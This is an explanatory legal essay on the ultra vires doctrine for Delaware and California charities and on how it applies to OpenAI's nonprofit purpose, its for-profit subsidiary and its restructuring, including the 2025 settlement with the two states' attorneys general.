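# The ultra vires doctrine for charities and OpenAI's commercial activities

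## When is a charity's act ultra vires, and who can challenge it?

Ultra vires is Latin for "beyond the powers". In corporate law it describes an act outside the powers or purposes set out in an organisation's founding document. For a Delaware corporation that document is the certificate of incorporation, which must state the corporation's purpose. Businesses rarely worry about the doctrine any more, but charities still have to, because a charity owes it to the public to pursue the purpose in its certificate. Critics of OpenAI, the AI developer that began in December 2015 as a Delaware charity, have relied on the doctrine to attack its for-profit business and its restructuring.

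The classic ultra vires case is the English decision *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875). The company's founding document allowed it to make and sell railway carriages and to work as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors agreed to finance the building of a railway in Belgium, but the company later backed out, and the contractor, Riche, sued. The House of Lords held that the contract had been void from the start. Even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have made it valid, because shareholders could not approve something the company had no power to do.

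The rule protected investors in one kind of business from having their money spent on another. It also made contracts unreliable, because either side could escape a deal by arguing that the company had lacked the power to make it. Drafters responded by writing broader and broader purposes, until statutes let a company state that it may carry on any lawful activity. A Widener Law blog post calls such clauses ubiquitous, and a company that has one can hardly exceed its purposes without breaking the law.

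A charity cannot avoid the doctrine by giving itself unlimited purposes, because federal tax law requires its founding document to limit it to charitable and similar purposes. Some charities' certificates of incorporation still state broad purposes, but OpenAI's limits it to artificial intelligence that benefits the public.

### Delaware's section 124

Delaware narrowed the old doctrine by statute in 1967. Under Section 124 of the Delaware Code, *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*, no act of a corporation, and no transfer of property to it or by it, is invalid merely because the corporation lacked the capacity or power. A cancer charity that orders opera costumes, for example, still has to pay for them. Lack of power can be raised in only three kinds of proceeding.

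A stockholder may sue the corporation to stop the act or the transfer. If the corporation is carrying out a contract, the court can set the contract aside, but only if everyone who signed it is a party to the case and the judge thinks it fair. The court may compensate a party harmed by this for its losses, but not for the profits it expected.

The corporation may sue its present or former directors or officers for the damage their unauthorised act caused, but this suit does not undo the deal. A receiver or trustee can bring the suit on the corporation's behalf, as can stockholders through a derivative suit.

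Finally, the Attorney General may sue to dissolve the corporation, or to stop it from carrying on unauthorised business.

The section does not mention donors, customers, competitors or the people a charity serves. Charities also have no stockholders, and for a long time it was unclear how much of Delaware's corporation law applied to them. The state's single general corporation statute was written mostly for stock companies. As Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher recount in *New Day for Nonstock Corporations*, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, refused in 1994 to assume that "stockholder" throughout the statute included the members of a nonstock corporation (one without shareholders, the form most Delaware charities take).

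The legislature settled the matter in 2010 by adding section 114 to the Delaware Code. Under section 114, *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024), references to stockholders count as references to members, with some exceptions. Section 124 is not one of them, so a member of a nonstock charity can ask for the same injunction as a stockholder in a company.

This helps only if the charity has a member who is willing to sue. Nonstock corporations have had to have members since the 2010 reform, according to Fox Rothschild's *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Brings Clarity to Nonstock Corporations*, but charities without any still appear in court. *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026) concerned a foundation whose certificate stated that it had neither stock nor members. Its founder was the sole director, and when he died in 2022 nobody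 had authority to run it. His widow could not inherit a membership. Wright, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, also cited older authority that donors who have given money away for good, and their heirs, have no standing (no legal right to sue) over how a charity uses it. Having members also helps little if the directors are the only ones, since the people who could seek the injunction are then the people who approved the act.

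In practice, that leaves the attorney general to challenge the act. The named beneficiaries of a private trust can go to court for themselves, but a charity's beneficiaries are the public, or some indefinite part of it, and the common law has long made the attorney general their representative.

### *Oberly v. Kirby*

The leading Delaware case on what counts as ultra vires for a charity arose from a family quarrel. Fred M. Kirby founded the F.M. Kirby Foundation in 1931 for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes. Its certificate required at least three members at all times and gave the members the power to elect directors and new members. By 1973 his grandson Fred was the only remaining member, although Fred's three siblings sat with him on the board. In 1984 Fred secretly made his wife and four children members.

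Fred told his siblings two years later. They responded with a bylaw amendment that made the directors the only members, which would have pushed his family out. He and his family then voted the siblings off the board. The siblings sued, and the Attorney General joined the case on behalf of the public.

The Attorney General also made his own complaint about a 1985 share swap. About 80% of the foundation's assets were shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired. Under a federal tax rule, the foundation had until 1986 to cut its stake in the company from 15% to 2% or pay an extra tax. Alleghany took back about 1.1 million of its shares in exchange for 2.06 million American Express shares, at market prices. All four of the foundation's directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock. The foundation's long-time lawyer negotiated the swap without an investment bank to advise on fairness or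 the authority to look for another buyer.

Justice Walsh wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of decisions that are valid on their face, whether made by those who run a charity or a business. But the people who control a charity have an extra duty to further its purpose and protect its assets. An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals or puts its assets at risk violates its certificate of incorporation and is therefore ultra vires.

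This test differs from the one in *Ashbury*, where the judges compared the company's new business with a list of permitted businesses. Walsh's test depends on an act's effect, so even something a charity does every year, like selling shares or electing a director, could be ultra vires if it endangered the charity's purpose. The test is also vague. Apart from those two adjectives, the court did not indicate how likely or serious a threat must be, and nothing Fred had done was close enough to being ultra vires to show where the limit is.

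The siblings lost because they could not show that the foundation had suffered. During Fred's time in charge, its assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million and its annual giving from $200,000 to $8 million, and nobody proved that he had profited from his position. He may have shown "a lack of brotherly regard", but he owed his duties to the foundation, not to his siblings. Their bylaw amendment failed because it conflicted with the certificate, under which members choose members. Fred had also broken the certificate by leaving the foundation short of members for eleven years. Walsh thought a suit to make him appoint some would have succeeded during that time, but Fred had appointed them before anyone sued.

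Walsh scrutinized the share swap much more closely because every director had a conflict of interest. He borrowed the "entire fairness" test from business law, under which conflicted directors must prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair. The directors passed because the foundation had to sell to someone, any other buyer would have wanted a discount, and the foundation got the full market price. The Attorney General pointed out that Alleghany saved $26 million in tax and did not share the savings. Walsh answered that a fair price depends on what the shares were worth to the foundation, not to Alleghany.

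The Attorney General had also objected to a system in which beneficiaries depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Walsh rejected this objection because Delaware law gives the Attorney General the job of protecting beneficiaries, and an Attorney General who lets a conflicted transaction pass in effect ratifies it for them. The worry is real, though it is odd for an Attorney General to raise it.

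### Does an ultra vires act bind the charity?

The charity had no independent directors to approve the Alleghany swap, but in footnote 17 Walsh considered what would have happened if it had. In a business, courts normally don't intervene when directors with no stake in a deal approve it. Walsh wrote that a court would review a charity's deal more closely. If disinterested directors approved a transaction that posed a clear threat to the charity's purpose or assets, their approval would itself be ultra vires "and therefore not legally binding". The Attorney General could still challenge the deal, though at the very least the burden of proof would shift to him. Walsh did not decide how strict the review should be.

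The words "not legally binding" are hard to reconcile with section 124, under which lack of power does not make an act invalid. Walsh did not mention the section. His remark was in a footnote and did not affect the result, and such a remark cannot override a statute.

Both can be right if Walsh is read as writing about the directors' approval, which usually protects a deal from review, rather than about the deal itself. If the approval does not bind, the Attorney General can bring the deal before a judge, but the deal was not necessarily void from the start. This seems the better reading, although no court appears to have adopted it.

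Recent decisions on ordinary companies support the opposite view. *Michelson v. Duncan*, an older Delaware case, distinguishes ultra vires acts, which are void, from acts beyond the managers' authority, which are voidable, meaning valid until a court sets them aside (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The Delaware Supreme Court repeated this distinction with approval in its 2026 *Moelis* decision, about a contract that gave a company's founder a veto over his board. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred*, the ruling means that a governance provision is void only if the corporation could never lawfully adopt it, and voidable if the corporation could have adopted it in some proper way. The Court of Chancery worked through the new test in *Dollens v. Goosehead* (Delaware Courts, June 2026) and noted that ultra vires has a narrow meaning in this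 context, including acts that the charter specifically prohibits and acts contrary to basic principles of fiduciary law.

For a charity, much then depends on whether it could have reached the same result lawfully, for instance by amending its certificate first. If it could, the act is voidable, and a challenger may lose simply by waiting too long. If it could not, the act might be void, and delay would be no defence. Neither *Moelis* nor *Dollens* involved a charity, so this is extrapolation.

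Timing therefore matters, as a 2012 merger case shows. The certificate of SRA International, a Virginia contractor, allegedly required equal payment for every common share in a merger. When a private equity firm bought the company, its founder, Ernst Volgenau, rolled part of his stake into the new business, an option the other holders did not get. A Pennsylvania transport authority that had owned shares sued. It asked for an injunction but dropped the request, and the merger closed.

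In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012), Vice Chancellor Noble held that section 124 protected the merger, so the authority could no longer argue that SRA had lacked the power to merge. The authority could still sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty, because section 124 covers the validity of a corporation's acts and gives no immunity to the people who caused them. Noble added that knowingly causing a corporation to violate its certificate is much like causing it to break the law, which Delaware courts usually treat as disloyalty.

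Before closing, a member or the Attorney General can ask a judge to stop an ultra vires deal. After closing, a member is mostly left with a claim for money against the directors, and that money would go to the charity because it suffered the loss. The Attorney General has more options. Section 124 lets him stop unauthorised business that is still going on, and in *Oberly* Walsh accepted that courts can remove a faithless director of a charity. But section 124 does not list a suit to reverse a completed transfer for lack of power, so anyone seeking a reversal would be safer with a fiduciary claim as well.

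The Widener Law post argues that Noble went too far, because section 124 deals with corporate purpose and the unequal treatment of shareholders is a different sort of wrong. If that is right, the section covers less than Noble assumed, but it would still cover a charity that abandons its purpose, which is the standard case of acting ultra vires. The post adds that if a court can't undo a deal after closing, a stockholder has a much better argument for an injunction beforehand.

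### Three claims that look alike

Lawsuits against charities tend to mix claims of ultra vires action, breach of fiduciary duty and breach of charitable trust. Whether an act is ultra vires depends on the charity's certificate. If the certificate commits the charity to cancer research, and its directors sell the laboratory at a fair price and build an opera house with the money, they have acted ultra vires even if they acted honestly.

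Now suppose the directors sell the laboratory to one of themselves for half its value and spend the proceeds on cancer research. The proceeds still serve the charity's purpose, but the directors have favoured a colleague over the charity. The claim is therefore for breach of fiduciary duty, which depends on how directors behave.

Suppose a donor gave $1 million expressly for leukaemia and the directors spent it on lung cancer. The charity's certificate of incorporation allowed this and nobody profited, but the spending violated the terms of the gift. The directors therefore breached a charitable trust, which is a binding duty to use particular property for a stated charitable purpose.

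The claims can overlap. A half-price sale jeopardises the charity's assets, so under *Oberly* it could be ultra vires as well as disloyal. The plaintiff's choice of claim still matters, because section 124 restricts only arguments about the corporation's power.

In Delaware, most gifts to a charity do not create a charitable trust. *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, another family dispute, shows this. The heirs and associates of William H. Donner, who had founded several charities, could not agree on how his foundation should spend its money. The directors split the foundation by granting about 55% of its assets, roughly $25 million, to a new foundation with the same purposes. One of Donner's adopted daughters objected that trustees may not hand over trust funds for someone else to manage.

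In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), Justice Wolcott assumed that the challenger was right about the rule for trustees but held that it did not apply, because Donner had given the money outright. Such a gift obliges the corporation to use the property for its corporate purposes and not to act ultra vires, but only express conditions on a gift create a trust in the strict sense. The foundation's certificate covered anything that would promote "the well-being of mankind and the alleviation of human suffering" and let it endow other institutions. The size of the grant was for the board to decide.

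In *Oberly* the Attorney General again tried to apply trust law, which almost never allows a trustee to engage in self-dealing. Walsh refused for much the same reason as Wolcott, reasoning that a founder who sets up a corporation instead of a trust has chosen the more flexible rules, and that courts should respect that choice.

### California's stricter rule

By contrast, California courts ordinarily apply the rules for charitable trusts to charitable corporations. The main authority is a 1964 case about the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons in Los Angeles, which had trained osteopaths since 1914. In 1961 most of its trustees set out to turn it into a conventional medical school. They dropped "osteopathic" from the name and applied for accreditation by the mainstream medical bodies. Three of the 26 trustees sued. The Attorney General declined to act, reasoning that the change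 would not harm the public interest.

Justice Traynor, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), held that the Attorney General had used the wrong test. A charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also do good. If the complaint was accurate, the college existed mainly to train osteopaths and had raised money on that understanding for decades, although its articles of incorporation (California's name for the certificate) also mentioned all branches of learning about health. The ruling only let the case go ahead, so Traynor did not have to decide whether osteopathy differed enough from ordinary medicine.

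Traynor also let the three trustees sue without the Attorney General's permission. An attorney general may never hear of wrongdoing that a fellow trustee sees first-hand, or may be too busy to pursue anything short of a serious public harm. Justice McComb dissented, arguing that the statute gave the job of enforcement to the Attorney General alone. Traynor's view survives in section 7142 of the California Corporations Code, which lets an officer, a director, or a member acting in the corporation's name sue over a breach of charitable trust. The Attorney General can also sue, as can a "relator", a private person whom the Attorney General permits to sue in the state's name. Section 7142 covers mutual benefit corporations, and section 5142 has a matching list for public benefit corporations, which include most California charities.

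The California rule can stop a charity from giving up its primary purpose even for other charitable work that its articles allow, as a 1977 appeal shows. Queen of Angels was a Catholic hospital charity in Los Angeles with money troubles. According to Quimbee's *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, it planned to lease the hospital to an outside operator and use the rent to open free clinics in poor areas. Its articles allowed other medical charity besides running a hospital. The charity asked the courts to declare the plan lawful, with the Attorney General as defendant, and lost. Presiding Justice Kaus, in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, accepted that it could spend some of its money on other things, but held that it could not give up the hospital, because running one was its primary purpose.

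A Delaware court might well have allowed the clinics. Free care for the poor was within the charity's stated powers, and under *Denckla* the board may choose among permitted uses unless its choice threatens the charity's goals in the way *Oberly* describes. The two states may also differ on whether a charity can escape its original purpose by rewriting it. If assets stay bound to the purposes for which a charity received them, as in *Holt*, the new purpose can govern only assets received afterwards. Delaware courts judge a charity's acts by its certificate, but neither *Denckla* nor *Oberly* settles what happens to money the charity already holds when the certificate changes.

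## Did OpenAI's business and restructuring plans exceed its stated purpose?

The OpenAI nonprofit rewrote its purpose in 2020, so anyone who accuses it of acting ultra vires has to say which version it exceeded. The original certificate from December 2015, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's charity registry, gave the specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology" related to AI. It stated that the technology "will benefit the public" and that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means publishing it for anyone to use. It also stated that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

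In April 2020 the nonprofit adopted a new purpose clause. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a complaint to California's attorney general from a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, quotes it. The specific purpose is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. The corporation may also support the safe development and distribution of the technology. The clause replaces the earlier commitment to seek to open-source technology with one to "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable", and keeps the ban on private gain.

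The 2015 purpose was to provide funding, and a charity that only gave grants to university laboratories could have met it. The 2020 purpose is to achieve an outcome, which is much harder to do by giving grants. Critics of OpenAI's closed, paid products therefore have a stronger argument under the 2015 text, while those who object to the nonprofit giving up control of the laboratory have a stronger one under the 2020 text. OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary while the 2015 clause was in force and proposed the 2024 plan under the 2020 clause.

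OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yet in its April 2025 answer to Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it had had "one mission" since its founding, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The state's announcement in Delaware News (2025) also attributed that mission to the corporation formed in 2015.

The petitioners argue that the amendment was an "illegal diversion" of charitable assets. In their view, OpenAI dropped open source to please investors and could not use donations it already held, or products built with them, for the new mission. They admit that open-source AI raises real concerns. In response, OpenAI cites a January 2016 email exchange in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that "it's totally OK to not share science" once the technology got closer, and Musk agreed. The clause's wording helps OpenAI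 more than the emails do. Because it includes "seek to" and "when applicable," a board could hardly violate it by keeping one model private, though a policy of never publishing anything would be harder to defend.

Another article of the 2015 certificate made the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated to the purposes in Article THREE", the purpose clause. If that means the purposes as they stood in 2015, the amendment could not free property the charity already held. If it means the purposes as amended, the directors could change the purpose of all the charity's property by amending the clause. The certificate provided that there would be no members, but the bylaws made the directors the only members and gave them a vote on amendments. Under either document, no outside member could have gone to court to object.

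### The OpenAI Charter

The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles on OpenAI's website, but critics often quote it as if it were the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's lawyers add to the confusion by citing "the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" for the mission, because "charter" can also mean a certificate of incorporation. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also contains a "stop-and-assist" promise that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first.

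Breaking the Charter is not in itself ultra vires, because a court determines the corporation's purposes from its certificate. The 2020 purpose clause uses the Charter's wording for the mission but leaves out stop-and-assist. Still, the Charter could help a court interpret the certificate, for example by supplying the definition of AGI that the purpose clause lacks. According to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware signed by legal experts, nonprofits and former employees, Delaware courts consider outside evidence only if the certificate is ambiguous, while California courts also consider it to prove any meaning that the words could reasonably bear.

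The Charter also has some force as a contract. The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an OpenAI affiliate, puts the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. That binds the people who signed the agreement but gives the public no right to enforce the Charter.

### Could the nonprofit own a business?

A charity may own a profitable company. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) gives the example of the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the corporation behind the Firefox browser. The 2015 certificate let the nonprofit do anything lawful for a nonprofit "in furtherance of its purposes". This power is broad enough to cover setting up a subsidiary, but it does not make profit one of the purposes. Even the petitioners call the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019 "technically acceptable", because the nonprofit's board had clear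 control.

OpenAI set up that structure because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. According to Not for Private Gain, it had raised $130.5 million from donors as a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers cite GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, as an example of the computing power required. It needed more than 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 had two years earlier. The new subsidiary, OpenAI LP, could sell investors a share of future profits up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the business, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and, by the petitioners' count, about $13 billion in all.

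The petitioners object that investors' returns might never reach the cap of 100 times their investment. Citing press reports, they put Microsoft's share at 75% of profits until it recovers its investment and 49% after that, up to a limit of about $92 billion. The nonprofit would get 2% in the meantime. OpenAI replies that investors and staff profit because the mission needs their money and work, and that this is not the private enrichment charity law forbids. In principle OpenAI is right, since a charity that pays interest on a loan also enriches the bank. But if the nonprofit gave investors far more than it had to, the deal might have jeopardised its assets, which *Oberly* also treats as ultra vires.

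The nonprofit also moved its staff, research and computing resources into the subsidiary. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit received in return a capped stake worth the full market value of those assets, based on an independent valuation, plus its right to the profits above the cap. OpenAI did not disclose the amount of the valuation. The petitioners complain that the nonprofit failed to report the transfer to California's attorney general. OpenAI says the nonprofit reported it, and cites an annual filing from November 2020, about twenty months after OpenAI announced the new structure.

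A challenger would therefore have to prove that the price was too low or that the nonprofit had not really kept control. A profitable subsidiary alone does not prove either. Delaware's section 124 would also protect the completed transfer from a challenge based only on lack of power.

### Had the business taken over?

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, thinks the nonprofit's control exists only on paper. Its main evidence is from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Staff and Microsoft pressed for his return, and within days he was back and the directors most critical of him had resigned. In January 2024 the group asked California's attorney general to investigate whether to seek the nonprofit's dissolution (Public Citizen, 2024).

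In its September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business. It pointed out that OpenAI had called for regulation in 2023 but by 2025 wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. It criticised the appointment of a BlackRock executive to the nonprofit's board and OpenAI's reported plans to invest in a brain-interface company that Altman was co-founding. It also cited a suicide and a murder-suicide that had followed extensive use of ChatGPT. Public Citizen wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its assets, including control of the business, given to independent charities. It had earlier pointed to section 284 of the Delaware Code, which lets the Attorney General seek to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse of its corporate powers".

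The petitioners made a similar argument about Altman's return. OpenAI replied in its letter of 15 May 2025 that virtually all of its employees had supported Altman and that the petitioners had no evidence they did so for money. The nonprofit then added five independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft never had a vote on the board and gave up its observer seat in July 2024. OpenAI also argued that the business was serving the charity's purpose, since more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT and anyone could use it for free.

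Public Citizen's case relies little on the certificate's text. The "express purpose" the group quoted in 2024, research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", comes from the description of activities on the 2017 registration form. Some of its examples are also weak. A charity can oppose state AI laws or recruit a financier without abandoning its purpose, and under *Oberly* judges do not second-guess such choices. Altman's outside investments are a question of fiduciary duty rather than corporate purpose.

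The events of November 2023 are more serious, because the 2019 structure depended on the nonprofit having real control. But a board that gives in to its staff has not necessarily exceeded its powers. The board may have thought that losing almost all of them would wreck both the laboratory and the mission. To win under *Oberly*, Public Citizen would need to identify decisions that put profit first and threatened the charity's goals, and the proof would probably be in board minutes and internal emails.

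Dissolving OpenAI might not protect its mission either. Under the 2015 certificate, the remaining assets could go to any tax-exempt charitable, educational or religious organisation, or to a government for a public purpose, whether or not the recipient worked on AI.

### Could the nonprofit give up control?

The plan OpenAI proposed on 27 December 2024 raised the ultra vires question most directly. OpenAI's for-profit arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. (California uses the same name for a kind of charity.) The nonprofit would receive shares at a price set by independent advisers and run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

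OpenAI gave two main reasons for restructuring. The first was that investors wanted ordinary shares, and the existing structure did not let the board directly consider their interests. According to OpenAI's court filing, investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that released them from some commitments, or let them take money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. The second reason was that the plan would give the nonprofit far more money to spend and make it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

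On the same day, Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group, asked to file an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) in Musk's lawsuit. In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), the group argued that control over how AGI is built is itself a "priceless" charitable asset. It cited OpenAI's warning to investors that money might mean little after AGI, and Altman's statement that AGI would be built only once. If so, no buyer could compensate a charity for giving up its say over how AGI is built.

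Encode also pointed out that directors of a public benefit corporation owe no legal duty to the public the company is supposed to benefit, and it doubted that such a company could honour the stop-and-assist commitment. It quoted a 2022 message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety", a power the nonprofit would lose under the plan.

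In April 2025 *Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, made this an explicit ultra vires claim. Quoting *Oberly*, it argued that giving up control would pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the nonprofit's purpose, whatever the nonprofit received in return. Only shareholders, who have a financial interest in profit, could then sue the new company's board for striking the wrong balance between profit and public benefit. The letter compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

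The signatories cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case to support their claim that no price would be enough. The Milton Hershey School Trust wanted to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company, and the state's attorney general sued to stop the sale. By the signatories' account, the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate because of the "symbiotic relationship" between trust and company. The precedent is weak in Delaware because it concerned a trust in another state, not a charitable corporation. But the facts are more favorable to OpenAI's critics than those in the Hershey case, because OpenAI's purpose concerns the technology its company is building, while a school does not need a chocolate company to teach children.

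The certificate's text partly supports the critics. The stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. General spending on health or education, such as an ordinary grant to a hospital, would not do that, but projects that spread the benefits of AI, such as AI tutoring, would fit the 2020 clause. However, the purpose clause does not require the nonprofit to control a company.

The signatories rely mostly on past statements by OpenAI's leaders to show that nonprofit control is essential. In 2023 Altman told Congress that the structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission, and he put nonprofit control first among its safeguards. In 2019 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it had not chosen a public benefit corporation because it needed custom rules, including full control by the nonprofit. These statements are good evidence that OpenAI once thought nonprofit control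 important, but they do not meet the *Oberly* requirement to prove that losing it in 2025 would endanger the mission.

Twelve former employees also relied on this kind of evidence. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept their brief on 11 April 2025 (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). They argued that giving up control would "fundamentally violate" the nonprofit's mission (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). The judge refused the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her. A forum post quoting her order, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, suggests that timing also mattered, since Encode's brief had arrived while she was still considering an injunction. OpenAI later quoted the former employees in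 its defence because they had called the 2019 structure a "crucial part" of its strategy.

OpenAI's best reply is that controlling a failing laboratory would do little to advance the nonprofit's purpose. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and neither has a charity's duty to the public. If OpenAI could not raise money on normal terms, the nonprofit might keep full control of a company that no longer influenced how AGI turned out. A judge would have to weigh that risk against the risk of giving up control, and the *Oberly* test gives little guidance on how to do so.

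The signatories answered that investors' dislike of profit caps explained why OpenAI might remove the caps but not why the nonprofit had to give up control. Their argument gained support on 5 May 2025, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, while the business would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. If that structure could attract enough capital, the mission did not require the nonprofit to give up control.

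They also disputed that the nonprofit would be richer, arguing that it would exchange its existing economic interest for shares of similar value, with no stated payment for control. It could already make grants, and had made about $2.6 million worth in its most recently reported year. This argument concerns assets rather than goals, and it is easier to prove because a valuer can estimate what control of a company is worth. But it is in tension with the claim that control has no price, since a large enough payment would resolve the objection.

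Public Citizen's evidence also complicates the signatories' argument, because if the nonprofit was already a rubber stamp, it had less control to lose. The signatories reply that ignoring a duty does not end it, and that the attorneys general should enforce it instead of letting OpenAI discard it.

OpenAI did not have to defend the 2024 plan in its letter of 15 May because it had already dropped the plan's most important part. It told California that the petitioners were trying to stop "a restructuring that is not being contemplated". It also denied breaching any charitable trust, and argued that even if all its assets were held in one, they consisted mainly of its interests in the subsidiary, which nobody had diverted. That answers a complaint about missing property, but not Encode's argument that control is also an asset. Under *Oberly*, a charity can endanger its goals while keeping every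 share it owns.

In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain also objected to the new plan, because the new company's directors would not have to put the mission above everything else unless its certificate required it. The existing subsidiary's operating agreement already required the mission to come first. The 2025 recapitalisation would have to address this objection.

### Delaware or California law?

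The petitioners wanted California law to decide whether OpenAI's plans exceeded its stated purpose. Courts normally govern a corporation's internal affairs by the law of the state where it is incorporated. The petitioners accepted that Delaware law governs matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but they cited *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California decision, for an exception when another state has a more significant relationship to the dispute. OpenAI had always been headquartered in California and had built up its charitable assets there. OpenAI declined to argue the point, saying in a footnote that it was not worth addressing while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general. *Not for Private Gain* cited cases from both states.

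The choice between California and Delaware law could have decided the outcome. The 2024 plan closely resembles the hospital lease that failed in *Queen of Angels*. The clinics planned in that case were at least within the charity's articles, and OpenAI could not say the same of general work in health care. Under California law, the critics could argue that the nonprofit was abandoning its primary purpose, without having to predict whether AGI would turn out worse, but in Delaware they would have to show that the plan threatened that purpose.

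California law would also strengthen the complaint about open source, because money donated before April 2020 might still be tied to the 2015 purposes. But the petitioners would have to trace that money into products that OpenAI built years later, mostly with billions of dollars from investors.

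## What did the Delaware and California attorneys general require?

Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could each have asked a court to block OpenAI's restructuring, but they negotiated instead. On 28 October 2025, both announced that they would not object to a revised plan. In return, OpenAI promised to keep the nonprofit in control of the company and to make decisions about safety without considering profit.

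### What each office could have done

Jennings had authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under section 124, she could have sued to stop it from carrying on unauthorised business, or to dissolve it. Under *Oberly*, she also represents the charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

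Bonta had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in California. California's Government Code section 12598 gives him the main responsibility for protecting such assets and ensuring that charities follow their articles. Under section 12588, he can investigate whether a charity is pursuing its stated purposes, and can require people to testify under oath and hand over documents. He could then have asked a court to enforce a charitable trust or recover property for the charity, and to make the defendants pay his legal costs. Under section 12591, no court may change or end a charitable trust unless he is a party to the case, so if OpenAI held its assets in such a trust, it could not have asked a judge to release them without involving him.

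Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have hurt it, because it had limited time to restructure. The refund terms in its October 2024 funding round gave it two years, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald. A later $40 billion round depended on OpenAI finishing by the end of 2025.

### The two reviews

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after press reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit. In a letter quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), she asked OpenAI's lawyers to show her the terms of any deal before completing it, so that charitable assets would not pass to private interests "without due consideration". Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, responded that the nonprofit would receive full value for its stake.

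Jennings disclosed the investigation in late December in an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk was then seeking an injunction against the restructuring. Jennings said her job was to ensure that the conversion served the public interest and that the price was fair. These are separate questions, since a fair price would not resolve Encode's objection to giving up control.

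Musk's lawyers welcomed the investigation but told the judge that Delaware had already failed to do its job, according to *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025). One of them, Marc Toberoff, urged both attorneys general to let outside investors bid for the nonprofit's stake, but neither office required an auction. An auction would have put a price on control, but it would also have given control to the highest bidder, which the plan's other critics did not want.

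Bonta, California's attorney general, was less involved in the case. According to a forum post, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, Musk had named him as a defendant, and his office asked to be dismissed from the suit but took no side on the substance.

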